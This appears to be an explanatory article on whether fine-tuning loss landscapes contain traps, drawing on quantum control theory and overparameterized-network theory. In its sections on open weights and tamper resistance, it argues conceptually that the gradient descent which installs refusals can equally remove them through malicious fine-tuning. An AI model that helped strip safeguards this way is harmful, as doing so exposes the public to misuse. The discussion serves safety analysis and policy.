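# Traps in fine-tuning landscapes and what their absence means for safety training

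## Fine-tuning, loss landscapes and traps

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after an earlier, usually much larger, round of training. Developers fine-tune large language models to follow instructions, answer in a useful form and refuse dangerous requests. The training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps, each meant to lower a measure of error, and researchers usually picture this as a walk downhill across a landscape. A trap is a hollow where the walk ends even though there is lower ground elsewhere. Whether traps exist affects how reliably training produces the behaviour developers want and how easily somebody else can train that behaviour away.

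### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A loss function compares the network's outputs with the training examples and gives a single number, which is large when they disagree. Once the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of those parameters.

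The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope per parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

new θ = θ − α · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the step size. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a small random sample of the data at each step, which makes the updates noisy. Either way, each update uses only the slope at the current point, so regions of lower loss further away don't affect it.

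### From base model to assistant

Language models go through this procedure several times, with different data. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, notes that base models do not follow instructions and indiscriminately reproduce the patterns of their training data, including misinformation and toxicity.

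Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts x with good answers y, and minimise

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the good answer. An answer with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum being averaged, one with probability 0.01 about 4.6, so the steepest slopes tend to come from answers the model finds unlikely. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, needed roughly 13,000 written demonstrations. Modern systems often use millions, many of them machine-made.

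Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses human judgements in place of example answers. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and generates no new answers during training (*Large Language Models*, 2026). For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace human judgement.

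These later stages can use a great deal of computing power. In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi website that it had made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 substantially more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

Safety training can use the same algorithms as other fine-tuning, with examples and rewards chosen for safety. *STAR-S* (2026), for example, teaches models to reason about safety rules. A moderation model keeps only the training examples that contain a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one. The developers then minimise the supervised loss above on both the reasoning and the final responses, and mix in general material so that the model keeps its other abilities. A safeguard is a tendency trained in this way, such as refusing to help with a weapon.

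### Minima, saddles, traps and plateaus

A real loss landscape has far too many dimensions to draw, but two are enough to show what can happen. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use this function:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which is zero at the critical points (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient descent started exactly at a critical point stays there. The points (0, −1) and (0, 1) are local minima, meaning that no nearby point has a lower value. The origin is a saddle point, because the function increases away from it in the x direction and decreases in the y direction. Both minima have the value −0.25, so the loss is the same whichever one a run reaches, and the function has no trap.

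Adding 0.1y to the function tilts the landscape and creates a trap. The minima shift to about y = −1.05, where the loss is −0.35, and y = 0.95, where the loss is −0.15. The shallower minimum is the trap, and the saddle between them is near y = 0.10. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at y = 0.5 settles at y = 0.95, while a run that starts at y = 0 reaches the better minimum. If the starting value of y is random between −1 and 1, about 45% of runs end in the trap, and more training does not get them out.

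Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the dividing line, and a random start has probability zero of landing there. Lee and colleagues proved that random starts also avoid strict saddles in general, meaning those with at least one direction of downward curvature, provided the step size is small enough. Their theorem doesn't rule out traps, because gradient descent may still converge to a bad local minimum.

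Raising the tilt from 0.1 to 0.385 removes the upper hollow, and the only critical point left is the good minimum, near y = −1.15. But the slope around y = 0.58 is only about 0.0001, so a run from y = 1 takes almost 2,400 steps to reach y = 0, compared with about 170 at a tilt of 0.4. This nearly flat stretch is a plateau, and anyone who watched the loss for only the first two thousand steps would probably mistake it for a trap.

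### The Jacobian and its rank

The loss is one number, but it is computed from many outputs, and a good deal of the theory is about how freely training can move those outputs. Take a miniature network with three parameters, a, b and c, and two outputs, u = ac and v = bc. Its Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each parameter:

| | change in a | change in b | change in c |
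|---|---|---|---|
| response of u | c | 0 | a |
| response of v | 0 | c | b |

The rank of the table is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move the outputs. With two outputs, it can be at most two. At a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the rank is two because a small change to a moves only u and a small change to b moves only v, so together they can move the outputs to any nearby values. At a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, the bottom row is all zeros, so the rank drops to one, and no small change to a single parameter moves v. Parameter settings where the rank drops are called singular points.

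For a squared-error loss, the gradient equals the transposed Jacobian times the vector of output errors. If the Jacobian's rank equals the number of outputs, that product is zero only when every error is zero. So a critical point with nonzero error can occur only where the Jacobian's rank is below the number of outputs.

Suppose the target is u = 0, v = 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. At the singular point both outputs are zero, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient vanishes, so gradient descent started there does not move. But the point is only a saddle, because raising b and c together by 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.495. Losing rank is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trap in this setting. A theorem in control theory builds on the same relation.

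In a real network, the table has a column for every parameter and a row for every output on every training example. Full rank in this sense requires at least as many parameters as outputs to fit, which is why much of the theory concerns overparameterized networks, those with more parameters than training outputs.

### Existence, reachability and speed

When training disappoints, people tend to say that the model "cannot learn" the task. That can mean that no parameter setting does the job, that a good one exists and gradient descent ends up elsewhere, or that gradient descent would get there if anyone waited long enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give the distinction a formula. Write F* for the lowest loss the network can attain, F(w∞) for the loss after infinitely long training and F(ŵ) for the loss where training actually stopped. Then

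F(ŵ) − F* = [F(ŵ) − F(w∞)] + [F(w∞) − F*]

The last bracket, which Sun and colleagues call the infinite-time error, measures reachability. It is zero if training converges to a local minimum and there are no traps. The bracket before it is the error from stopping early, so it measures speed. Existence concerns F* itself. If even the best setting fits badly, the network lacks the capacity, and a perfect landscape would not help. Sun and colleagues treat behaviour on inputs outside the training data as a further kind of error. This matters a good deal for safeguards, because the absence of traps in the training loss does not guarantee good behaviour on those inputs.

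Ordinary training can miss a good setting of a model's weights even when one exists, as happened with multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small, two-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got less than 1% right when trained on questions and answers alone. The same design reached 100% when the training data first included the written-out intermediate steps and then gradually dropped them.

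In the failed runs, the network learned the outer digits and one more, and then the loss on the four middle digits stopped falling. A larger, twelve-layer network stalled in the same way. Bai and colleagues conclude that training is stuck in a local optimum, but their evidence is a flat loss curve, which a long plateau would also produce. Whether gradient descent succeeds depends on how the network represents the problem, not only on the task. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a 321-parameter network of a different design that learns multiplication perfectly and generalizes to numbers 683 times longer.

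Gradient descent can be too slow to be useful even when it would end at a good minimum. A single saddle usually causes only a modest delay. On the function x₁² − x₂², with a step size of ¼, each step multiplies x₂ by 1.5, so a run that starts a millionth away from the line x₂ = 0 is at distance 1 from it after about 35 steps. A series of saddles can cause a much longer delay. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddles in succession and comes closer to each than to the one before. The number of steps grows exponentially with d. The minima at the end are mirror images of one another, so none is a worse place to finish, but plain gradient descent would not reach any of them in a useful time. Adding small random perturbations wherever the gradient is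 tiny reduces the number of steps to a polynomial in d.

Du and colleagues designed their function to be difficult, so it does not show that neural networks behave this way. However, early experiments suggested that slowness was the more common problem. According to the survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), Dauphin and colleagues looked for bad local minima in network training, found none, and identified plateaus as the bigger challenge.

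### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Open models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

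Hosted services now offer a more convenient way to fine-tune a model than downloading its weights. The start-up Thinking Machines sells Tinker, which lets researchers and developers train open-weight models without managing the computing infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight models on Amazon's cloud. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

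All these routes use the update rule given above, which works the same way no matter who chose the examples. A developer can train a model to refuse by lowering a loss that is small when it refuses, and someone else can remove the refusals by lowering a loss that is small when it complies. Full rank helps both of them, because if small parameter changes can move the outputs in any direction, they can also move them back.

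Policy writers disagree about restricting downloads of model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions don't address the weakness, because it extends to every model its owner lets customers fine-tune. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that closed services are exposed, but argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. OpenAI's timetable supports the second view on at least one point, since the owner of a service can close it but nobody can recall a downloaded file.

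A safeguard for an open model has to be judged by how well it withstands later training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires any safeguard added after pretraining to survive adversarial fine-tuning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments to include malicious fine-tuning. Both aim for what is usually called tamper resistance, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights.

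When developers train a language model to be safe, can gradient descent get stuck at a result worse than the best one available, or do the conditions that rule out such traps hold? If they hold, how much harder is it to build a safeguard than to train it away?

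## Three conditions that rule out traps in control theory

Control theory studies how to steer a system by varying an input over time. In quantum control, the system is usually an atom or a molecule and the input is a laser pulse, which might be shaped to break a chosen chemical bond. To search for a suitable pulse, researchers typically divide it into short time slices and adjust the field strength in each, so there may be several hundred variables.

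Researchers first expected good control pulses to be very hard to find, because quantum systems respond to fields in counterintuitive ways and a space with so many dimensions seemed likely to be full of traps. But gradient methods found good pulses in the vast majority of applications, as Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz (2017) recount in *Control landscapes for a class of non-linear dynamical systems*. *Quantum Control Landscapes* (Chakrabarti and Rabitz, 2007) called optimal pulses "surprisingly easy" to locate. By 2011, the number of search steps seemed hardly to depend on the system's complexity, and Moore and Rabitz tested this in *Exploring Quantum Control Landscapes* on model systems with 5 to 100 states.

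Rabitz, Hsieh and Rosenthal had already proposed an explanation in *Quantum Optimally Controlled Transition Landscapes* (2004). They studied the probability of moving a quantum system from one given state to another, and concluded that this landscape has no traps if the system is controllable and nothing restricts the pulse. Later work showed that the result also assumes the Jacobian has full rank at every pulse. Most of the dispute has since been about this assumption.

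Control researchers usually maximize an objective instead of minimizing a loss, so for them a trap is a local maximum that is lower than the global maximum.

### From a control to a final state

Write w for the control, meaning the whole course of the input over time. The end-point map V takes each control to the state that the system reaches at a fixed final time T, and a function J scores that final state from 0 to 1. The control landscape combines the two:

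F(w) = J(V(w))

A neural network has the same two stages, from parameters to outputs and from outputs to loss. The derivative of the end-point map, DV, corresponds to the network's Jacobian. Machine-learning researchers often study the Jacobian's rank through a matrix called the tangent kernel.

For example, the state of a cart on a frictionless track is its position and velocity, and the control is the force on it over time. A brief push at time t that adds speed p raises the final velocity by p and the final position by p(T − t). With T = 1, a push at the start changes position and velocity equally, while a push at the end changes only the velocity. Combining the two pushes can move the final state in any direction, so DV has rank two. If only the push at the start is available, position and velocity can only change by equal amounts, and the rank is one.

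### The theorem and its proof

Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz state the theorem for any system whose rate of change is a smooth function of its current state and the control. It has three conditions:

- Global controllability: for the given time T, some control takes the system from any state to any other.
- Local controllability: at every control, small changes to the control can move the final state in any direction. In other words, DV has full rank everywhere.
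- Unrestricted controls: every smooth function of time is available as a control.

The objective J must also be smooth, with a single global maximum and no other local maxima, though it may have saddles. If all three conditions hold, the landscape F has no traps.

The proof starts from the chain rule. A small change δw in the control moves the final state by DV δw, which changes the objective by

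δF = ∇J · (DV δw)

At a critical point, this is zero for every δw, so either ∇J is zero or ∇J is perpendicular to every direction in which the control can move the final state. Local controllability excludes the second possibility because, if DV has full rank, some δw moves the final state along ∇J. For that δw, δF = |∇J|², which is positive unless ∇J is zero. So every critical point of F is a control whose final state is a critical point of J.

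By assumption, such an end point is the global maximum of J, a global minimum or a saddle. Near a minimum or a saddle there are states with a higher score. Because DV has full rank, nearby controls reach every state close enough to the current end point, including some of these higher-scoring states. The only local maxima are therefore controls that end at the best state, and global controllability guarantees that such controls exist.

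Each assumption rules out a different kind of failure. If J had a local maximum below its global maximum, every control that ended there would be a trap. Without global controllability, the best state may be unreachable. Without local controllability, the search can stop at a state from which J still slopes upwards, because small changes to the control can't move the state in that direction. The controls must be unrestricted because the proof requires a free choice of δw. If the field strength has an upper limit and a pulse is already at it, the apparatus may be unable to produce the δw that the proof needs.

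The theorem does not establish how fast gradient ascent will progress. The ascent can still slow down near saddles, and Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz note that proving convergence requires additional conditions. They tested the result on 100 random two-dimensional systems, each with ten goals and ten starting controls per goal. Of the 10,000 runs, 96% went straight to the goal. Another 2% ran out of time while still improving, and 2% stopped at the limits of numerical precision. Small random changes to the control improved every one of these, so none was in a trap. But the researchers had discarded any system that failed a test for local controllability, so the runs check the theorem but not how often its conditions hold.

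Linear systems very often meet the conditions. For these systems, global and local controllability are equivalent, and a system with randomly chosen coefficients has both with probability one. Adding a nonlinear term preserves local controllability as long as the term changes slowly enough from state to state.

### Singular controls and transversality

A control is singular if DV loses rank there, so that small changes to the control can't move the final state in some directions. Quantum systems have many singular controls. Often the goal is a particular evolution operator, the matrix that maps every starting state to its final state, such as a logic gate in a quantum computer. Wu, Dominy and colleagues proved in *Singularities of Quantum Control Landscapes* (2009) that for this kind of goal every constant field is singular, including a laser that is switched off.

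In a system with N levels, N² functions of time determine how a small change in the field moves the evolution operator. Under a constant field, N of these functions are constant in time, and together they count as only one independent function, so the rank is at least N − 1 below full. With two levels, the missing direction can be an overall phase, which has no physical effect. With three or more levels, strict local controllability fails somewhere in every system of this kind.

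A singular control need not be a trap, just as the singular point of the miniature network described earlier was only a saddle. It can be a trap only if the missing directions are the ones that lead uphill. Transversality, a weaker condition than full rank, therefore requires only that wherever ∇J is nonzero, some small change in the control moves the final state at least partly along ∇J. For the evolution operator of a four-level system, full rank requires 15 independent directions, while transversality requires one suitable direction. *Common Foundations of Optimal Control Across the Sciences* (Russell and Rabitz, 2016) describes transversality as being able to steer the system up the landscape.

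Transversality is enough for the first half of the proof. But at a saddle of J, ∇J is zero, so every control satisfies the condition as just stated. To leave the saddle, the control must be able to move the state in a direction in which J curves upwards, and a singular control may not be able to do this.

Wu and colleagues computed singular controls numerically and looked at the landscape around them. Traps were possible in principle, but they found none.

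### Are almost all quantum systems free of traps?

Russell, Rabitz and Wu (2016) made a much broader claim in *Quantum Control Landscapes are Almost Always Trap Free*. They argued that singular controls cause traps only in a null set of quantum systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of having such traps.

Their proof first assumes that an experimenter can set every entry of the Hamiltonian, the matrix that governs the system's evolution, separately in each time slice. With that much freedom, they argue, the end-point map has full rank everywhere. They then fix the entries one at a time. At each step they apply the parametric transversality theorem, a standard result in geometry, and conclude that only a null set of fixed values can introduce singular critical points. A numerical search through 100 random four-level systems found no such points. They acknowledge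 that the result does not yet cover the common case of systems controlled by a single laser field, because they have not shown that these systems lie outside the null set.

Zhdanov (2018), in *Comment on "Control landscapes are almost always trap free"*, found two mistakes in the proof. One concerns the edges of the control space. The proof uses fields of limited strength, so a field already at its maximum can only be weakened. Zhdanov gives an example of a two-level system with a trap where every control is at its maximum.

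The other mistake is more serious. The geometric theorem applies to one height of the landscape at a time, and the proof treats it as if it applied to all heights at once. A function simpler than Zhdanov's own counterexample makes the difference clear:

f(x, c) = x³ − 3x + c

If both x and c can vary, this function has no critical points, since raising c always raises f. Once c is fixed, f has a local maximum at x = −1, which is a trap because f is higher wherever x is greater than 2. The trap's height is c + 2, so at any given height almost every c is safe, with one exception. The exceptions for all heights together fill the whole line, so every c has a trap at some height.

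Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz had noticed this possibility in their own paper and called it "highly implausible", but could not exclude it. Russell, Wu and Rabitz published a reply to Zhdanov in 2018, which Zhdanov dismisses in a note added to the comment. The three-condition theorem does not depend on the disputed proof. But without that proof, nobody can assume that a particular quantum system has no traps just because almost all are supposed to have none.

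### The three-level atom

The best-known difficult case is older than the claim about almost all systems. Pechen and Tannor, in *Are there traps in quantum control landscapes?* (2011), considered an atom with three levels that starts in level 1. The laser can move it between levels 1 and 3 and between levels 2 and 3, but not directly between 1 and 2. The atom is still controllable, because it can get from 1 to 2 by way of 3. The aim is to reach level 2, with a penalty for ending in level 3:

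J = P₂ − λP₃

Here P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of ending in levels 2 and 3, and λ is a positive number. The best possible value of J is 1. With the laser off, the atom stays in its initial level and J is 0.

Under a weak field of strength ε, the system reaches level 3 in one step, with probability generally proportional to ε², and level 2 in two steps, with probability proportional to ε⁴. For small ε the penalty therefore outweighs the gain, and J falls below zero. The gradient at zero field is zero, and no direction has upward curvature. Pechen and Tannor call such a point a second-order trap because it looks like a local maximum when judged by first and second derivatives alone.

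Transversality doesn't rule out this failure. At zero field the final state is a saddle of J, since moving the atom straight towards level 2 would raise the score. But the laser doesn't connect levels 1 and 2, so that direction is missing from DV. Pechen and Tannor showed that, for a suitable starting state and objective, second-order traps of this kind can occur whenever a direct transition between two levels is forbidden.

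They left open whether these points were true traps, then answered the question in *Quantum control landscape for a Λ-atom* (2012). Zero field is not a local maximum. A weak constant field that lasts exactly one period of the transition between levels 1 and 3 removes the ε² contribution to P₃, because the effects from different parts of the period cancel. The ε⁴ contribution to P₂ remains, so J rises. A second-order trap may therefore have a way up that appears only in the third or fourth derivatives.

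Climbing can still be very slow. The function y⁴ − x² has the same shape near the origin. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent takes about 1,240 steps to reach y = 1 from y = 0.1, and about 125,000 from y = 0.01. With the same step size on the ordinary saddle x₁² − x₂² described earlier, starting ten times closer to the origin adds only about 116 steps.

Pechen and Tannor saw the same thing in simulations of the atom. They started from random pulses, allowed at most 1,000 steps and counted a run as successful if it came within 0.1 of the maximum. When the initial field strengths were all between −0.2 and 0.2, all 100 runs failed. With a range of −1 to 1, hardly any failed. Some of the runs that started close to zero succeeded when given more steps, as expected if they were slow rather than trapped. A method that also estimates the curvature failed less often.

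Rabitz, Ho and colleagues (2012), in *Comment on "Are There Traps in Quantum Control Landscapes?"*, replied that the theory had never covered singular points, which Chakrabarti and Rabitz had discussed in 2007. They also objected that the problem cases need special Hamiltonians, fields and objectives. In several thousand of their own simulations, the second-order trap had no effect unless they deliberately started very close to zero field.

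The two sides' simulations of the three-level atom largely agree, and they disagree mostly about how much the special cases matter. If couplings are random numbers, a coupling of exactly zero has probability zero, but in real atoms symmetry forbids many transitions, which makes their couplings zero. Zero field is also a natural place to start a search. Still, anyone who knows of the problem can avoid it in this atom by starting from a stronger random pulse.

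### Limits on the controls

Both sides report more trapping when the controls are limited. Rabitz and colleagues attribute one reported case to too short a control time, and say that lengthening it removes the trap. Russell and Rabitz note that a cap on the total energy of the field can introduce traps, although nobody has a general formula for when this happens.

Fixing a control can create a trap. The function x³ − 3x + c has an uphill direction at every point when c is free to vary, but fixing c makes x = −1 a trap. In general, a landscape with few controls is a slice through a landscape with more controls, and a point with an uphill direction in the full landscape can be a local maximum of the slice.

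Parameterized quantum circuits nearly always have too few controls. These circuits are sequences of adjustable operations on a quantum computer, whose settings an ordinary computer trains much as it would train a neural network. A circuit on n qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, has 2ⁿ levels, and producing an arbitrary evolution operator takes at least (2ⁿ)² parameters, which is more than a million for ten qubits. Practical circuits have far fewer, and traps are common in them, according to Ge, Wu and Rabitz (2022) in *The Optimization Landscape of Hybrid Quantum-Classical Algorithms*. They cite one class of simple quantum neural networks in which, for some datasets, the number of traps grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

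Adding parameters can reverse this. Ge and colleagues describe circuits with a critical number of parameters. Above that number, the relevant rank reaches its maximum almost everywhere in simulations, and training becomes much easier. The critical number depends on how large a set of evolutions the circuit's operations can generate, so it may be well below the number needed for arbitrary evolutions.

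However, a circuit deep enough to pass the threshold may have a barren plateau, a landscape on which the typical gradient shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. With many qubits, the gradient at almost any random starting point is too small to measure without an enormous number of repetitions. The search can then hardly move, so removing the traps is of little practical use.

### The dispute in 2026

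Recent results by Pechen and Volkov suggest that the 2012 reply was too optimistic for some systems. In *Diverse Efficiency of Observable Optimization for Four-Level Quantum Systems with Higher-Order Traps*, Pechen and Volkov (2026) proved that zero field is a fifth-order trap in certain four-level systems, meaning no direction leads uphill in the first five orders of the Taylor expansion. They then ran 500 gradient searches for each of several starting ranges.

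In one system, 98.8% of runs failed when the initial field strengths were between −0.1 and 0.1, and none failed once the range reached 1.4 either way. This fits the claim that the trap matters only close to zero. In the other system, where each level connects only to its neighbours in a chain, the failure rate never fell below about 20% and rose slightly for the widest ranges, so starting further from zero was not a complete remedy. Limiting the field strength during the search typically made failures more common in both systems. A run counted as failed if it had not reached 0.999 out of 1 within 2,000 steps, so the failures include slow runs, and the experiment does not establish that a fifth of runs in the second system were in true traps.

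Some true traps do exist. *Phenomenon of a stronger trapping behaviour in Λ-type quantum systems with symmetry* (Volkov, Myachkova and Pechen, 2024) mentions systems with four or more levels that have traps when the control time is fairly short but not when it is longer. The paper describes the general question of whether traps exist as "not yet fully solved even now".

Rabitz and colleagues at Princeton regard the question of traps as largely settled. Chen, Herr and Rabitz (2026), in *The Prevalence of Straight Shots in Control Space*, write that control landscapes have been proven almost always free of traps, given controllability, transversality and unrestricted resources. They also found more than 10,000 straight lines through control space along which the objective climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 without falling. This is good evidence that easy routes are plentiful, but their algorithm was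 looking for such routes, so the number is little evidence of how often an ordinary search succeeds.

Other researchers have adopted the Princeton view. *When Does Adaptation Win?* (2026), a paper on quantum control, relies on the result for almost all systems without mentioning Zhdanov's objection. But it cautions that no such general theorem is known for open systems, which interact with their surroundings, as real quantum devices do.

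Because the general proof has a gap, it is safer to check the conditions for each system individually. Mathematicians have done this for the simplest case, isolated two-level systems, and proved that they have no traps.

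## The counterpart in overparameterized networks

The control theorem carries over to neural networks with few changes, because its proof rests mainly on the chain rule. Suppose a network has m parameters and its training set fixes n numbers in total, one for each output on each example. Write w for the parameters, y for the n targets and F(w) for the n outputs that the network actually produces. (In the control theorem, F was the landscape itself. Here it takes the place of the end-point map V.) The squared-error loss is

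L(w) = ½‖F(w) − y‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The terms then match up as follows:

| Control theory | Neural network |
|---|---|
| control | parameters w |
| final state | outputs on the training set, F(w) |
| objective J, to be maximized | loss as a function of the outputs, to be minimized |
| global controllability | for every list of targets, some parameters produce it |
| local controllability | the Jacobian DF has rank n at every w |
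| unrestricted controls | every parameter can take any value |
| transversality | wherever outputs and targets differ, some small parameter change lowers the loss to first order |

The theorem also requires that the objective itself have no traps. Squared error meets this requirement because it is a bowl-shaped function of the outputs, with its lowest point at y.

Training a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, can itself be described as a control problem. *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory* (2020) treats the layer number as time and each layer's weights as the control at that time. Training then means finding one control that carries every training input to its target. Because the same weights act on all the examples, the state to be steered is the whole list of examples. *Training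 Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) extends this picture to transformers, where the pieces of text in one input also influence each other as they pass through the layers.

### The tangent kernel and the PL* condition

The tangent kernel is the Jacobian times its transpose:

K(w) = DF(w) DF(w)ᵀ

The matrix K has one row and one column per training output. The entry for outputs i and j is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two outputs' responses to that parameter. A step taken to correct one output also moves the other if this entry is large, but not if it is zero. A small gradient step of size α changes the outputs by about −αK(F − y).

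The tangent kernel K has n eigenvalues, none of them negative. A zero eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of outputs that no small parameter change can move, so the network is locally controllable exactly when K has no zero eigenvalue.

The size of the smallest eigenvalue also matters. The gradient of the loss is DFᵀ(F − y), so

½‖∇L‖² = ½(F − y)ᵀ K (F − y) ≥ ½ λ ‖F − y‖² = λL

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at w. If λ is at least some positive number μ throughout a region, then everywhere in that region

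½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

This is the PL* condition, a variant of an inequality that Polyak and Łojasiewicz studied independently in the 1960s. The original has L minus its lowest possible value on the right-hand side. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out that checking the original at a single point requires knowing that lowest value. PL* takes the lowest value to be zero, which is reasonable when the network can fit its training data exactly.

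Under PL*, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no traps and no saddles with a positive loss. The inequality also gives a speed. If training moves continuously down the gradient, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which is at most −2μL, and therefore

L(t) ≤ L(0) · exp(−2μt)

If training takes discrete steps of a small enough size α, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − αμ. For α = 0.1 and μ = 1, 44 steps are enough to cut the loss to a hundredth of its starting value. For the same α and μ = 0.01, the bound guarantees that reduction only after about 4,600 steps.

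The kernel K does not depend on the targets y. Suppose we train a model either to refuse a set of prompts or to comply with them, starting from the same weights and applying squared error to the same outputs. Both runs then begin with the same kernel and an equally good bound on the gradient, though the model's initial outputs may be further from one set of targets than the other.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021) also prove a converse in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. If K has a zero eigenvalue at some point, there is a list of targets for which PL* fails at that point. A guarantee for every list of targets therefore requires K to have full rank. For one particular list, transversality is enough to rule out a zero gradient, since it requires only that K(F − y) is nonzero while errors remain.

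### Two outputs and three parameters

The miniature network used earlier has parameters a, b and c and outputs u = ac and v = bc. Its tangent kernel is

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | a² + c² | ab |
| v | ab | b² + c² |

The eigenvalues are c² and a² + b² + c², so the smallest is always c².

Take the targets u = 0 and v = 1 again, and start at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The outputs are 1 and 0, the errors are 1 and −1, and the loss is 1. The kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 2. The gradient is (1, −1, 1), so ½‖∇L‖² = 1.5, which is above the 1 that PL* requires. One step of size 0.1 gives a = 0.9, b = 0.1, c = 0.9 and lowers the loss to about 0.74. With very small steps, the run ends at a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 with zero loss. Along that path, c² drops to about 0.59 and then rises back to 1, so PL* holds throughout with μ = 0.59.

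If training starts at a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.01, the Jacobian still has full rank, but the smallest eigenvalue is only 0.0001. The loss is about 0.5, and a step of size 0.1 lowers it by about 0.00002. The saddle described earlier is at c = 0, and the region around it where the loss falls slowly is a plateau.

Whether the gradient vanishes at a singular point also depends on the targets. If the targets were u = 1 and v = 0, the only error at the same point (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0) would be in u, which training can still move by changing c. The gradient would then be nonzero even though the rank is one.

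### How large a region training needs

PL* at the starting point alone guarantees very little, because training moves the parameters and K changes with them. Liu and colleagues calculated how far the condition has to extend. Let B be a bound on how fast the outputs can change per unit of distance in parameter space. If PL* holds with constant μ in a ball around the starting point w₀ with radius

R = 2B‖F(w₀) − y‖ / μ

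then the ball contains parameters that fit the data exactly, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to such a point exponentially fast. So the theorem establishes existence as well as reachability and speed. What the landscape looks like outside the ball makes no difference. The solution can't be arbitrarily close either, since the outputs have to travel a distance ‖F(w₀) − y‖ and the nearest solution is therefore at least ‖F(w₀) − y‖/B away.

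Gradient descent can reach the target even when the theorem doesn't apply. It does so in the miniature network started at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, where the formula requires a radius of at least 4 but the singular points with c = 0 are only 1 away. The theorem does apply to small corrections. From a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, it covers any target within about 0.04 of the current outputs.

Other versions of the result also trade the starting loss against the state of the kernel. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, assume that the Jacobian starts well away from losing rank and changes at a limited rate. They show that training stays in a neighbourhood where the Jacobian has full rank, provided the initial loss is below a threshold. The threshold scales with the sixth power of the Jacobian's smallest singular value (the square root of K's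 smallest eigenvalue), so halving that singular value with everything else fixed makes the permitted initial loss 64 times smaller.

For transformers, Barboni and colleagues prove exponential convergence if a part of the tangent kernel is positive at the start and the initial loss is below a constant times (λ₀/N)³, where λ₀ measures how positive that part is and N is the number of training examples. They also show that it is positive for several broad kinds of input. But their transformers have only attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text. They assume infinitely many of these layers, each with possibly infinitely many attention units. The limit on the initial loss is also strict, since doubling the number of examples would cut the permitted loss to an eighth even if λ₀ stayed the same.

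Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for gradients estimated from random samples of the data. Convergence is again exponential, with high probability, but PL* has to hold in a ball whose radius grows with the number of examples and the desired level of certainty. Belkin explains why sampling noise does not prevent this convergence. When the network can fit every example exactly, the loss on each one goes to zero, so the differences between gradients from different samples shrink away as training approaches the solution.

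### Why width helps

Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy PL* in a ball of any chosen radius around a random starting point. At a random start, the smallest eigenvalue of K is typically positive and hardly depends on the width, as long as the training data are not degenerate. In a wide network with a linear output layer, K barely changes inside the ball, because the curvature of the outputs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above zero throughout the ball.

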